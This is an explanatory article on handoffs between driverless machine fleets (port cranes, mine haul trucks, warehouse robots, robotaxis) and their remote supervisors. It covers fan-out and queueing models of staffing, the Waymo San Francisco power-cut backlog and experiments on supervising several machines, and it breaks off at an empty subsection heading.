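# Handoff failures between driverless machine fleets and their remote supervisors

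## How driverless fleets are supervised, and what a handoff is

A driverless fleet is a group of machines, such as cranes, haul trucks, bulldozers or warehouse robots, that do most of their work with nobody on board. A few people in a control room watch them on screens and step in when a machine gets stuck or is about to do something it shouldn't. Ports tend to call these people remote operators and mines call them controllers; "supervisor" here means either. Field workers are usually near the machines too, on foot or driving ordinary vehicles, and depend partly on the control room to learn what the fleet will do next.

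A handoff is a transfer of control or responsibility. Handoffs happen throughout the day, such as when a crane stops and a person takes over, when the person finishes and the crane resumes, or when one supervisor replaces another at the end of a shift. Several of the best-documented accidents in driverless fleets happened around a handoff. Some office workers now have a similar job directing several AI agents at once (AI models that carry out multi-step tasks, such as writing code or sending email, with little human input), so the experience of ports and mines is relevant to them too.

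The fleets are growing quickly. In 2022, 1,070 autonomous haul trucks were at work worldwide, according to *Human Aspects of Automation and New Technology in Mining* (Burgess-Limerick, Horberry and colleagues, 2024), a white paper for the Australian coal industry's research programme. GlobalData's *Development of Autonomous Trucks in the Global Mining Sector, 2026* (2026) gives 5,684 for July 2026, two-thirds of them in China, although that count includes trucks that are only equipped to run without a driver. Mining Technology, using GlobalData's figures, reported that China had 562 in 2024 and 2,090 a year later. Single sites have fewer trucks, but still a large number for a handful of people to watch. The Roy Hill iron ore mine in Western Australia runs 78, according to The Construction Index's *Autonomous trucks haul half a billion tonnes* (2026), and the English port of Felixstowe has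 ordered a third batch of driverless trucks that takes its fleet to 100, according to Port Strategy's *Felixstowe scales autonomous truck fleet* (2026).

### A shift at a container terminal

A container terminal is a storage yard with ships on one side and road trucks and trains on the other. In a fully automated terminal, driverless carriers bring containers from the quay to the yard, where stacking cranes on rails pile them in long blocks. Burchardkai, Hamburg's largest terminal, has 57 stacking cranes over 19 blocks, according to ABB, which supplied the automation. Each block has three cranes, one of which is large enough to pass over the other two. People still drive the carriers there, but at the Victoria terminal in Melbourne the carriers are driverless too. *Victoria International Container Terminal Deploys Hybrid Automatic Container Carriers* (Maritime Logistics Professional, 2026)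 reports that four more have just gone into service.

Software makes nearly all the choices on an ordinary shift. A terminal operating system chooses the container, its destination and its place in the queue, and an equipment control system turns that job into movements for a particular crane or carrier. The crane travels, lowers, lifts and stacks without manual control. The supervisor has a control station, camera views from the crane and readings from the automation. ABB's *Remote crane operations* describes the supervisor as acting only when required.

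Handoffs are common when a crane serves a road truck, because the driver comes from outside the terminal, may have parked crookedly and may be standing next to the cab. Konecranes' *Remote Operating Station (ROS)* says that people must load and unload trucks, for safety reasons. Henriksson, in *Next level remote operations*, written in 2018 for the rival supplier ABB, said that stacking cranes could already set a container down on a truck by themselves and that a person had to step in only for "exceptions", the port trade's word for calls for help. Both firms were describing their own products, and practice differs from terminal to terminal. *Port Infrastructure* (2024), a report by the US Congress's audit office, GAO, describes some equipment that needs a person to guide the container through the final inches and some that does not.

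At Burchardkai the system sends such a job to a supervisor before the crane reaches its holding position, so the crane normally doesn't have to stop and wait. Less routine problems take longer to sort out. Saanen and Shirzad complain in *Human-Machine Interfaces* that terminal control systems provide poor support for handling exceptions and scatter the information over several programs. To find out why a carrier has halted mid-yard, a supervisor may have to look up its route, load and fault code in separate programs.

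### A shift at an open-pit mine

The BBC's *Up close with the 300 tonne driverless trucks* describes a visit to Greater Nammuldi, an iron ore mine in Western Australia where Rio Tinto runs more than 50 driverless trucks. Each truck follows a predefined course. Lasers and radars at the front and rear detect obstacles, and the truck slows or stops by itself in response. Some trucks stop easily, and the reporter saw a couple stopped by rough road alone.

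The supervisors sit in Perth, about 1,500 km to the south, and work from a virtual version of the mine. Anyone who wants to drive into the driverless area first logs on to the same system, and a supervisor confirms over the radio that the vehicle shows up on it. The software then draws a virtual bubble around the vehicle, and the trucks slow or stop to keep their distance from it. A screen in the cab shows the field worker where everything is and displays the trucks' "permission lines", which mark the stretch of road each truck is about to take.

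Hancock Iron Ore's *Mine Controller* (2026), a job advertisement for a similar control room in Perth, lists twelve-hour day and night shifts. Interruptions take up a good part of those hours. Field workers ask for access to a road, the network drops out, a truck slides on a wet ramp, or another breaks down. Burgess-Limerick and colleagues note that several of these can happen at once. If a truck fails to tip its load as assigned, the supervisor may have to check the signal light at the tipping point and then order the tip remotely.

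With other mining machines, a person does more of the work. A supervisor of semi-autonomous dozers teleoperates the first push of each job, driving the machine by hand from a distance. The dozer then repeats the push in the same strip of ground until it has finished the job or made twelve passes, and the supervisor then has to reconnect. Underground loaders drive and dump on their own, but a person fills the bucket by teleoperation.

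### A shift at a robotic warehouse

In one common kind of robotic warehouse, low wheeled robots slide under shelving units and carry them across a fenced floor to stations where people pick out the goods. Software chooses which robot fetches which shelf, reserves paths so that no two robots meet, and sends robots to charge. The supervisor typically has a map of the floor, with a symbol for each robot, and a running list of faults.

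The faults are often simple, such as a fallen box in the way, a robot that has lost its position, or a crooked shelf. The supervisor cannot pick up a box remotely, so a field worker has to walk in. The supervisor first uses software to close off part of the floor as an exclusion zone, an area that keeps people and driverless machines apart, and reopens it once the field worker has left. A single dropped box can therefore cause control or responsibility to pass between the robot, the supervisor and the field worker several times before the shelves move again.

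### Situation awareness and mode

To step in usefully, a supervisor has to know what is going on. Human-factors researchers call this situation awareness, and most of them start from the account in the engineer Mica Endsley's 1995 paper, *Toward a Theory of Situation Awareness in Dynamic Systems*. This account divides situation awareness into three levels: perceiving what matters, understanding what it means, and predicting what will happen next. For example, a mine supervisor perceives that a truck has stopped, understands that a grader's bubble lies across the truck's permission line, and predicts that the truck will set off again without a command as soon as the grader leaves.

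Distance makes all of this harder. Mutzenich, Durant and colleagues (2021) argue in *Updating our understanding of situation awareness in relation to remote operators* that the established account of automated driving needs revising to include people outside the vehicle. Burgess-Limerick and colleagues found that supervisors of underground loaders in mines cannot feel how rough the road is, and may let the machines run fast enough to need extra repairs. One of these supervisors, unable to feel the bucket touch the ground, watched for the camera picture to shake instead.

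Distributed situation awareness is the same knowledge spread over several people and machines, none of which has all of it. When rain makes a ramp on a haul road slippery, for example, the supervisor can slow every truck on the ramp but can't see that it is slippery. The fleet slows down in time only if a field worker, who can see the ramp, tells the supervisor. Mining companies are increasingly moving their supervisors from the mine site to distant centres, which, according to the white paper, makes this exchange harder.

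A mode is a state, such as autonomous, manual or suspended, that determines who controls a machine and what it will do next. One drill rig comes with a wireless Xbox controller whose buttons and sticks do different things depending on whether the rig is drilling, setting up or driving. A supervisor who has lost track of the mode can press a button that would be correct in another mode and cause a movement they didn't intend.

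Haul trucks have two modes that are easy to confuse because the truck is stationary in both. A suspended truck stays where it is until somebody releases it. A truck in exception mode has stopped by itself, for instance because another vehicle was too close, and may restart by itself when the cause goes away, so only a suspended truck is safe to approach. Indicator lights on the truck show which mode it is in.

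### Four handoffs

A call for help passes control from machine to person. The machine detects something it cannot resolve, stops or prepares to stop, and sends an alert. Whoever answers has probably just been busy with a different machine and has to work out this one's situation from the screen, so an early call like Burchardkai's helps. Too many calls can also cause problems. At the Northparkes mine in New South Wales, the loaders' control system raised so many trivial fault alarms, each requiring acknowledgement, that at least once a supervisor failed to react to a critical one.

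In a restart, the handoff goes from person to machine. Sometimes the person only has to confirm that the way is clear. Mutzenich and colleagues describe a driverless shuttle in Bryan, Texas, that stops for a pedestrian or an object and waits for someone in a call centre to authorise it to continue. Nissan's process is more involved. A remote worker draws a path around the obstacle, then returns control to the vehicle, which drives the path. In both cases the person approves the restart knowing the scene only through cameras and sensors, and gives up control just as the vehicle begins to move.

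Supervisors also hand over to each other. At shift change, one briefs the next while the fleet keeps running, since working through breaks and shift changes is one of the attractions of driverless machines. The incoming supervisor therefore takes over machines that are already moving. But continuous running can also help the briefing. At Northparkes, the loaders' ability to keep working removed the time pressure and left supervisors longer to talk.

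A different handoff between people happens whenever the control room changes something that people in the field need to know about. WorkSafe Western Australia's *Mines Safety Significant Incident Report No. 226* describes a night shift on which a supervisor directed a truck round a turning loop. The loop existed in the control system, but nobody had signposted it or marked it on the ground. The driver of a water cart coming the other way did not know which path the truck would take, and the two vehicles collided.

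A handoff can also fail to happen when it is needed. A machine requests help only when it detects a problem. If its sensors miss the problem, or its software has no rule for it, the machine keeps working and its symbol on the supervisor's screen looks normal. In 2019 a semi-autonomous dozer at the Wilpinjong coal mine in New South Wales reversed into an excavator while its supervisor was tracing a fault on another dozer. Images from the reversing dozer's cameras were on the display, in a small side panel. The dozer kept trying to reach its programmed position, hitting the excavator repeatedly, and stopped about 14 seconds after the first contact, when it had lost traction and its control system faulted. The supervisor could have taken control in time only by checking on a machine that had given no sign of trouble.

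### How many machines per person

Reported staffing ranges from one machine per person to about 25. Most of the figures below come from the white paper, the BBC and ABB. The figure for Long Beach, California, comes from Eric Gonzales, who works at the container terminal there. He talks about "babysitting 32 cranes" in a promotional film, reported in Port Technology International's *Watch ABB's Final #RemoteCraneOperators Video*. Thiess, a mining contractor, gives a rough figure for a mixed fleet.

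| Machines | Reported ratio | Source and date |
|---|---|---|
| Automated stacking cranes | about 25 per person | ABB (vendor), undated |
| Automated stacking cranes, Long Beach | 32 over three desks | Port Technology International, undated |
| Ship-to-shore cranes | usually one per person | ABB (vendor), undated |
| Mine haul trucks | about 25 per person | BBC, undated; Burgess-Limerick and colleagues, 2024 |
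| Semi-autonomous dozers | up to four per person | Burgess-Limerick and colleagues, 2024 |
| Drill rigs | three per workstation | Burgess-Limerick and colleagues, 2024 |
| Underground loaders | three per person, four at a stretch | Burgess-Limerick and colleagues, 2024 |
| Mixed trucks, drills and dozers | up to 20 for two or three people | Thiess, about 2024 |

These numbers measure different things. ABB, which sells the equipment, gives 25 as the number one person can supervise. The Long Beach figure of 32 cranes over three desks, or about 11 per desk, describes one terminal on the day of filming. The figure for haul trucks is an average that leaves out the controller's colleagues. A mine supervisor quoted in the white paper describes one controller for 25 trucks "with one builder", a second person who prepares the virtual map. Including the builder lowers the ratio to about 12 trucks per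 person.

The share of the work left to the person varies even more. ABB points out that terminals that choose to keep parts of the process manual will have fewer cranes per person, and that ship-to-shore cranes still involve too many manual steps for one person to handle several. Informa Markets, in an announcement for an industry webinar, described remote crane work as anything from a few seconds of supervision per cycle to completing whole moves. The work also depends on the machine's surroundings. A stacking crane runs on rails in a block where nobody works on the ground, whereas a haul truck shares its roads with water carts, graders and light vehicles, and any of their drivers may call the control room.

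A ratio also doesn't show how many machines need attention at once, which models of fan-out, the number of machines one person can supervise, are meant to estimate. Nor does it show how tiring the work is. At Northparkes one supervisor could run four loaders, but the crews found that too tiring and settled on three. Some crews assigned three loaders to each supervisor, while others let any of the three supervisors on shift take any loader. The ratio is the same in both arrangements, but when loaders are shared it is less clear who should notice one that has gone wrong without alerting a supervisor.

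## Models of how many machines one person can supervise

Since the early 2000s, researchers have tried to calculate how many machines one person can supervise, mostly from two durations. Neglect time (NT) is how long a machine works acceptably without human attention. Interaction time (IT) is how long a person needs to deal with one machine before leaving it again.

### Fan-out

Olsen and Goodrich, in *Metrics for Evaluating Human-Robot Interactions* (2003), began with the share of a person's time that a single robot takes up, which is IT / (IT + NT). If one robot takes up a tenth of a person's time, that person can run ten of them. Fan-out is therefore the reciprocal, (IT + NT) / IT, which simplifies to:

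fan-out = NT / IT + 1

In the original paper, the two researchers called this "interaction effort" rather than interaction time because most of the work is mental and they had no direct way to time it.

*Validating Human–Robot Interaction Schemes in Multitasking Environments* (Crandall, Goodrich and colleagues, 2005) reaches the same formula by counting how many interactions fit into one robot's neglect time. After setting that robot going, a person can attend to others until its neglect time runs out. If three interactions fit into that time, the person can run three more robots, for a total of four.

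Crandall and colleagues present this as an upper bound, and only for robots that are identical and independent. They call robots independent if no robot can do another's job and no robot's performance depends on another's. For a mixed fleet, they check whether each machine's neglect time is long enough for the person to deal with all the others. One dozer that needs attention every ten minutes therefore limits the whole group, because the person has to be able to deal with all the other machines within ten minutes, however rarely those machines need help.

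Olsen and Wood, in *Fan-out* (2004), used a slightly different formula, AT / IT, where activity time (AT) is how long a robot makes useful progress after a command. Activity time equals neglect time (NT) plus whatever part of the interaction time (IT) the robot spends working. A car keeps moving while someone steers it, so the formula again gives NT / IT + 1. A haul truck that has stopped to call for help does nothing until help arrives, so the formula gives NT / IT. This is one lower because it leaves out the truck the supervisor is helping, which isn't working.

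Neither duration is easy to measure. Neglect time depends on how much decline in performance is acceptable, and Olsen and Goodrich point out that anyone can lengthen it by slowing the robot down, though the robot then gets less done. Olsen and Wood first tried giving a simulated robot a random position and goal and timing it until it arrived or got stuck. This gave results that were too high, because videotapes showed that people redirected robots before they got stuck and set short, easy goals because they didn't trust the robots with long ones. Estimating neglect time from a mine's log of calls for help could lead to the same error, since the log would leave out every occasion on which a supervisor stepped in without being called.

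Interaction time is a problem too, because it probably grows with the fleet. Olsen and Wood split it into choosing which robot to help, picking up that robot's situation, working out what to do, and giving the command. Choosing takes longer with more robots, and picking up the situation takes longer when the robots' problems are more varied. Software can do the choosing, but Olsen and Goodrich warn that the person may then need longer to understand a robot's problem because they don't know why the software picked it. The software may also pick badly. Olsen and Goodrich give the example of a security guard whose screen automatically shows the camera with the most movement, which on a windy night means it shows trees.

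Researchers still use the formula. *FleetScape* (Xu, Garcia and colleagues, 2026), a study of a mixed-reality display for drone fleets, cites it as a way to estimate the maximum number of drones one person can control, but also tests pilots directly.

### Waiting for a supervisor

Simple fan-out describes a supervisor who turns to each machine the moment it needs attention. Cummings and Mitchell (2008), in *Predicting Controller Capacity in Supervisory Control of Multiple UAVs*, dropped that assumption for uncrewed aircraft. People can solve only one complex problem at a time, so when two aircraft need help together, one of them waits in a queue. An aircraft also waits if the supervisor hasn't noticed that it needs help, which the paper calls a wait due to loss of situation awareness. With WT as the sum of both waits, the formula becomes:

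fan-out = NT / (IT + WT) + 1

A supervisor who notices a problem with an aircraft still needs time to rebuild an understanding of that aircraft. Cummings and Mitchell count this reorientation as part of interaction time. They could not measure it separately because their software recorded when a person selected an aircraft but not when the person understood the problem.

The waiting times came from an experiment in which twelve people each supervised four simulated military drones in two half-hour sessions. One session had seven events that forced a change of plan, and the other had thirteen. Three participants used each of four versions of the display. The plainest version was a table of text. In the most automated version, the software armed and fired weapons unless the supervisor vetoed the action within 30 seconds.

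Interactions lasted 82 seconds on average, and waits in the queue averaged 35 seconds. When a drone waited because its supervisor hadn't noticed it, the wait averaged 264 seconds. These unnoticed waits made up 63% of all waiting in the quieter session and 72% in the busier one. In the busier session, including the waits in the formula cut predicted capacity by 36% for the most automated version of the display and by up to 67% for the others.

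People struggled most with a display that highlighted busy periods ahead and recommended ways to avoid them. They became absorbed in improving the schedule and lost track of the drones.

Cummings and Mitchell tested only three people per display and caution against generalising from them. They also measured failure to notice indirectly, recording it whenever a drone needed attention and its supervisor was doing nothing, so someone thinking hard without touching the mouse could have counted as unaware. But a supervisor who misses a problem can leave a machine waiting far longer than one who is only busy, and a formula based only on neglect time and interaction time cannot account for that difference.

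### A worked example with 25 trucks

In a hypothetical mine, one supervisor oversees 25 haul trucks. Each truck runs for two hours on average before it calls for help, and each call takes three minutes. Simple fan-out is 120 / 3 + 1, or 41, so the supervisor should be able to handle 25 trucks comfortably.

Queueing models give a less favorable result. In the simplest, the single-server queue known as M/M/1, calls arrive at random and independently of each other, their lengths vary at random around an average, and one person answers them in turn. Twenty-five trucks make 12.5 calls an hour, and a supervisor who spends an average of three minutes on each can answer 20 an hour. The supervisor is therefore busy 62.5% of the time (12.5 / 20). Calls wait an average of five minutes before the supervisor starts on them, which is 0.625 divided by the spare capacity of 7.5 calls an hour.

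On average, a truck waits longer for the supervisor than the supervisor takes to handle its call, even though the supervisor is free for more than a third of the shift. This happens because calls arrive at random and sometimes bunch together, and a quiet half-hour earlier in the shift doesn't help the truck that is third in line. Variation in call length adds to the wait, which would be half as long on average if every call took exactly three minutes.

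If the supervisor needs one extra minute per call to work out what is going on, capacity falls from 20 calls an hour to 15. The supervisor is then busy 83% of the time, and the average wait rises from 5 minutes to 20.

This exaggerates the problem, because an M/M/1 queue assumes that calls arrive at the same rate however many trucks are already waiting, but stopped trucks make no new calls. A finite-fleet model, which engineers first used for mechanics looking after a row of machines, allows for this. The chance that *k* of the 25 trucks are stopped is proportional to (25 × 24 × …, with *k* factors) × (3/120)^*k*. Scaling these chances to add up to one gives a 41% chance that no truck is stopped, so the supervisor is busy 59% of the time and answers 11.8 calls an hour. At that rate, each truck completes a cycle every 126.6 minutes on average. It spends 120 of those minutes running and three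 getting help, which leaves a wait of 3.6 minutes.

| | 3-minute calls | 4-minute calls |
|---|---|---|
| Simple fan-out | 41 trucks | 31 trucks |
| M/M/1 queue: supervisor busy | 62.5% | 83% |
| M/M/1 queue: average wait | 5 minutes | 20 minutes |
| Finite fleet of 25: supervisor busy | 59% | 75% |
| Finite fleet of 25: average wait | 3.6 minutes | 8.5 minutes |

The finite-fleet waits are shorter, but the extra minute still more than doubles them. It also pushes the supervisor above 70% busy, the level beyond which people's performance drops significantly, according to several studies that Cummings and Mitchell cite. To stay below 70%, this supervisor could have at most 29 trucks if calls take three minutes, or 22 if they take four. If the mine assigned all 41 trucks that simple fan-out allows, the supervisor would be busy 90% of the time, the average wait would be about 14 minutes, and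 about five trucks would be standing still at any moment.

With the 3.6-minute wait included, the formula gives a capacity of about 19 trucks, fewer than the 25 that produced the wait, although the supervisor is free 41% of the time. The formula counts a truck's time in the queue as time that occupies the supervisor, but the supervisor spends that time helping other trucks. The wait also changes with the size of the fleet, so a wait measured with four drones is a poor guide to the wait in a fleet of forty. Cummings and Mitchell offer the result as an upper limit, not an accurate prediction. For a mine planning its control room, it is more useful to know how long a wait is acceptable.

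Supervisors can shorten the wait by sharing a fleet. In an M/M/2 queue, which extends the M/M/1 model to two supervisors, a truck waits 1.9 minutes on average if they share 50 trucks, compared with five minutes if each supervises 25 separately. But a supervisor responsible for 50 trucks knows each one less well. If that adds a minute of reorientation to every call, the average wait for the shared fleet rises to nine minutes, and separate fleets would be better.

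### When many machines call at once

All these calculations assume that trucks call independently of each other, which is a common assumption in models of remote supervision. *Cooperation for Scalable Supervision of Autonomy in Mixed Traffic* (2021), for example, uses it to calculate how many people would have to watch automated cars joining a motorway. In its model, cars arrive at each ramp at random and all requests go to one team. The number needed is the smallest team that keeps the risk of having too few people below a chosen limit.

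Assuming that machines need help independently of each other is reasonable for punctures and fallen rocks, but not for problems with a shared cause, such as a radio network, a software update or the weather. Suppose a network fault stops ten of the 25 trucks at once, and the supervisor has to check and release them one at a time, at four minutes each. The first truck gets attention immediately, the last waits 36 minutes, and the average wait is 18 minutes. During the 40 minutes it takes to clear all ten, the other 15 trucks will make about five calls about their usual problems.

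Hardly any of this would show up in an average, because forty minutes of extra work is less than 6% of a twelve-hour shift. *Reverse to Advance* (2026), a paper on training robots with occasional human help, estimates that ten robots would take up between 8.5% and 30.8% of one person's time, depending on the task, but notes that such averages "do not bound simultaneous alerts or waiting times".

Queueing theory can handle calls that arrive in groups. *Beyond Safety Drivers* (Daw, Hampshire and Pender, 2019) uses it to calculate staffing for a remote centre where requests come in large batches. Each batch comes from a single vehicle. When the vehicle expects trouble, software simulates several ways the next moments could go and sends them to several people at once. *Beyond Safety Drivers* also mentions disasters as a source of large batches, but a mine or robotaxi company using its method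 would still have to estimate how many vehicles one event could stop.

### The San Francisco power cut

On 20 December 2025 a power cut hit nearly a third of San Francisco and knocked out traffic lights across the city. Waymo's driverless taxis treat a dark signal as a four-way stop, but sometimes ask remote staff to confirm that it is safe to go. Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025), published a few days later, reports that the cars crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day and that the power cut "created a concentrated spike in these requests". The requests formed a backlog, and some cars waiting for an answer added to the congestion.

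Waymo (2026) filed a timeline with California's utilities regulator the following month. Signals began to fail around noon, and the cars coped for some hours. At about 3 PM the company started bringing some cars back because its own buildings had lost power. At about 5 PM requests rose well above their usual level and answers slowed, and at about 5:55 PM Waymo suspended the service. Between noon and 11 PM, 829 of its cars were in the affected area at some point, and they made 1,593 stops of two minutes or longer. In more than 96% of those stops, the car eventually drove on by itself. In the rest, staff or others had to fetch it. Waymo noted that the count includes stops with other causes, such as ordinary traffic.

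The delays also affected emergency services. According to SFCTA, the county transportation authority, Waymo's cars held up an ambulance for 40 minutes and got in the way of firefighters at two fires, one of them the substation fire that had caused the power cut. The surge of requests also slowed Waymo's answers on its hotline for emergency services. SFCTA says more than 1,500 taxis stalled, but that appears to be the number of stops.

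Waymo's remote staff do a narrower job than a mine supervisor. They answer questions from the cars but do not monitor the fleet. Waymo's *Advice, not control* (2026) reports that about 70 were on duty worldwide in February 2026 for a fleet of 3,000 cars, or one person for every 43. Waymo has not said how many were working on the night of the power cut. In a letter to the Office of Senator Edward J. Markey (2026), Waymo wrote that a typical exchange lasts seconds, after which the person returns to a shared pool, and that most questions are resolved before anybody answers. It plans staffing from request rates by city and time of day, and from forecasts of trips and mileage.

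With exchanges that short and a shared pool, a simple model would predict very high fan-out, and on most days it would probably be right. But request rates from ordinary days are a poor guide to what happens when hundreds of cars meet dark signals on the same evening. Philip Koopman, a specialist in self-driving safety at Carnegie Mellon University, told Fortune (2025) that the trouble looked like an "operational management failure" and not a failure of the cars' software. Waymo similarly said that it had introduced the confirmation requests out of caution early on, and was now adjusting them to the size of its fleet. Even if each check takes only a few seconds of somebody's time, as it would in a small fleet, the requests can overwhelm the staff of a large one if all the cars make them at once.

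The cars also were not independent in the sense Crandall and colleagues meant. A commentary from Stanford Law School's Center for Internet and Society noted that robotaxis were blocking other robotaxis, so freeing one might mean moving another first. Remote staff who answer requests in the order they arrive may try to help a car that is still blocked. The same could happen on a haul road, where a truck stopped on a narrow ramp holds up those behind it.

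Waymo's remedies address the shared cause. Staff can now mark an area as blacked out, which gives every car there the missing context and cuts the number of requests. A sudden rise in questions about dark signals also sets off an internal alarm. Senator Edward J. Markey's office asked seven companies how often their vehicles need remote help, and all seven refused to say (*Remote Back Seat Operators*). Without that rate, nobody outside the companies can calculate neglect time for a robotaxi or check how much Waymo's changes affect the load.

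### What the models leave out

In the queue models, a machine's trouble begins when it calls the supervisor, so the models leave out silent failures like the one at Wilpinjong. To catch those, the supervisor has to check machines that seem fine. In the 25-truck example, glancing at each truck for ten seconds every ten minutes would take 42% of the supervisor's time. Calls already take 59%, so the total would be just over 100%. Even on that schedule, a silent fault would go unseen for five minutes on average, and the Wilpinjong collision took only seconds.

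These models also treat a call as finished once the person answers it, whether or not the answer was right. *Remote Back Seat Operators* describes a Waymo car that passed a school bus that had its stop sign out, after relying on incorrect information from a remote staff member. Federal investigators at the National Transportation Safety Board established the sequence of events. A queue model would have recorded a quick and successful interaction. Supervisors facing a long queue have a reason to answer faster, and if they make more mistakes as a result, some of the machines will soon call again with a worse problem.

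The calculations above also leave out fatigue, using the same interaction time for the first hour of a night shift as for the twelfth. Reducing the workload isn't a complete solution, because situation awareness can also decline through boredom and complacency when there is little to do, as Cummings and Mitchell note. A supervisor who is busy 20% of the time looks very safe in a queue model but may be slow to notice a critical event.

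The models also make better automation look more helpful than it may be. In 1983 the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge argued in *Ironies of Automation* that designers automate the tasks they know how to automate and leave people with the rest, which tend to be the hardest. Because the machine also does the routine work that used to keep people in practice, they may well be less skilled than before when they take over in an emergency, even though taking over now requires more skill.

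When neglect time gets longer, interaction time can too, which limits the gain in fan-out. Suppose that in the truck example, three-quarters of the calls take one minute and the rest take nine, which gives the three-minute average. A software upgrade then removes all the one-minute calls, so each truck calls every eight hours instead of every two. A planner who kept using the old average would calculate a fan-out of 161, but the remaining calls take nine minutes each, so the correct figure is 54. If lack of practice then lengthens those calls to twelve minutes, fan-out falls to 41, the same as before the upgrade.

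## Experiments on supervising several machines at once

Bainbridge offered an argument but no experiment. In 1995 Endsley and Kiris tested part of that argument in *The Out-of-the-Loop Performance Problem and Level of Control in Automation*. They automated a navigation task with an expert system, a program that applies stored rules to make decisions, and studied how people coped when it failed. Participants with low situation awareness took longer to decide what to do after the failure. How much awareness people lost depended heavily on how much control they kept while the automation worked.

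This slow recovery is called the out-of-the-loop effect. Endsley and Kiris considered several causes, including lost skills, complacency and the different feedback people get once a task is automated. They concluded that awareness had most likely dropped because people had gone from working on the task to passively watching it. A supervisor of 25 haul trucks is passive towards at least 24 of them at any moment. Researchers have proposed partial automation to keep people involved, and *Level of automation effects on performance, situation awareness and workload* (1999) compares several levels between manual and fully automatic.

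### How researchers measure awareness and workload

*Multi-Robot Interfaces and Operator Situational Awareness* (Roldán, Peña-Tapia and colleagues, 2017) describes SAGAT, the most common way to measure situation awareness. The researcher pauses a simulation, blanks the screen and asks questions about the situation. In a mine simulation, the questions might be which trucks have stopped, why, and which will move next. The researcher then scores the answers against what was really happening. The method only works in a simulation, because a working mine can't be paused for questions, and people who expect questions may watch more carefully than usual.

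Researchers usually measure workload with a questionnaire called the NASA Task Load Index. People rate a task for mental demand, physical demand, time pressure, effort, frustration and how well they think they did. They also compare these items by how much each contributed to the workload. Other researchers measure the share of time a person is busy, or estimate workload from heart rate, breathing and speech. These measures can give different results, because a log of mouse clicks doesn't include time spent thinking.

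### More machines and less warning

Cummings and Mitchell mention earlier simulations in which one person controlled 1 to 12 aircraft, or 1 to 8 ground vehicles, depending partly on how much the machines could do alone. In another experiment, 42 US Navy personnel each monitored 8, 12 or 16 simulated missiles in flight and redirected them to urgent targets while doing secondary tasks. The missiles were highly autonomous, so participants replanned their missions rather than steering them.

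People supervising 16 missiles did significantly worse on three performance measures and had significantly lower situation awareness. The results also supported the 70% limit on busy time used in the truck example. The researchers noted that air traffic controllers' performance declines in a similar way when they handle 17 aircraft instead of 10 or 11.

In *Human factor influences on supervisory control of remotely operated and autonomous vessels*, Veitch, Alsos and colleagues (2024) found that people performed worse when supervising three vessels than when supervising one. This suggests that people can't attend to about a dozen machines of every kind. The 32 participants were either expert ship navigators or video game players. Veitch's published dataset describes the vessels as autonomous ferries, supervised from a simulated control centre on land. Each participant supervised one vessel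 or three, for five or 30 minutes, with or without decision-support software.

Two problems then occurred. The automation detected the first and handed over control, but it did not detect the second, so the participant had to notice it and take over. People had either 20 or 60 seconds to act. They did worse with three vessels than with one, with less time, and without decision support. Watching for longer affected how bored they were but made only a minor difference to performance.

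The second event resembles the Wilpinjong collision, where the dozer gave no sign of trouble. But participants always faced this event after the first, when they had practised once and knew that things could go wrong, so the two kinds of handoff are hard to compare. The experiment also measures the average effect of each factor better than the effects of particular combinations. Five factors with two settings each make 32 combinations, and there were 32 participants, so very few people can have faced three vessels with only 20 seconds to act and no decision support.

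It is still unclear how much warning a supervisor needs. *Time Budget for Merchant Ship Control Takeover* (2025) reports on a questionnaire that asked master mariners about this, and examines whether the time needed depends on experience, traffic, weather and fatigue. Such answers are useful for designing simulator exercises, but people may misjudge how fast they would react in an emergency they have never faced.

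Supervisors can also take control when they should have left the machine alone. *Do Not Adjust Your Set!* (2026) draws on a simulation in which participants monitored a small fleet of automated vehicles from a control centre but could not drive or advise them. A visual alert showing a vehicle's current operating state reduced unnecessary interventions. Without such an alert, supervisors can mistake a vehicle's mode, because one that has paused and is about to continue can look just like one that is stuck. In a busy control room, each unnecessary intervention also keeps another machine waiting.

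### Better displays

Roldán and colleagues tested whether a different display could raise supervisors' awareness. In Madrid, 24 people supervised replays of eight missions that two small drones had flown a year earlier. The drones had looked for fires and intruders in a room in Luxembourg measuring about five metres by seven. The researchers compared a conventional screen, virtual reality, and a version of each with added predictions.

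In one experiment, virtual reality improved situation awareness without increasing workload. An earlier comparison had found that virtual reality glasses could help people keep track of where drones were, but also increased their workload. The newer result suggests that virtual reality improves awareness and doesn't just make the display more comfortable. But participants only watched recorded missions and gave no commands, so the experiment could not show whether they would have stepped in sooner or made better decisions.

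The predictions made no significant difference. They came from neural networks that estimated how important each drone was to the mission at a given moment and how much danger it was in. To train the networks, one person watched mission videos and rated both. The networks followed the general rise and fall of these ratings but often missed the peaks, and their errors were about five times larger on new missions than on the training missions. The predictions may not have helped because a supervisor most needs a warning when risk peaks.

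In another drone simulation, software tracked the supervisor's eye movements to predict when they would miss a drone heading for damage. Alerting the supervisor at those moments halved the damage rate, which is stronger evidence than a higher awareness score because it measures what happened to the machines. Mutzenich (2022), in *Situation Awareness of Remote Vehicle Operators*, also measured performance, and found that people watching 360-degree driving videos reacted faster and more accurately with a headset than with a screen. The headset may not help people supervising a fleet, though, because that is a different job from driving one vehicle.

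### A field trial with about 100 robots

In November 2021 the US military research agency DARPA held the last exercise of a programme on robot swarms at an urban training site at Fort Campbell. In *Can A Single Human Supervise A Swarm of 100 Heterogeneous Robots?*, Adams, Hamell and Walker (2023) studied one team's supervisors, whom the team called swarm commanders. They concluded that one person can supervise a swarm of 100 robots of different types.

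The robots, small drones and ground vehicles, searched the site for printed tags that stood for hostile fighters, explosives, intelligence and the target of the mission. The supervisor could not see the robots directly. A virtual reality headset showed a model of the town with a symbol for each robot. Two people took turns as supervisor. Both had helped develop the system, had been on the project since 2017 and used the interface for three to eight hours a week. Shifts lasted from one to three and a half hours.

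Other team members helped the supervisor by changing drone batteries, acting as safety spotters and running the software that passed commands to the robots. One of these teammates also told the supervisor which plans and commands to issue. So the one person directing the robots did only part of a control room's job, much like the mine controller who works with a builder.

The figure of 100 robots includes simulated ones. On 16 November, when important visitors came to watch, the team set out 91 real robots, and the supervisor deployed 74 of them in the first 35 minutes. The team then added 30 simulated robots. The supervisor deployed 103 different robots in all, at least 12 of which must have been simulated. They did not all run at once, because drone batteries lasted 10 to 20 minutes and the exercise's simulated enemies disabled many robots early on.

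#### How the team estimated workload

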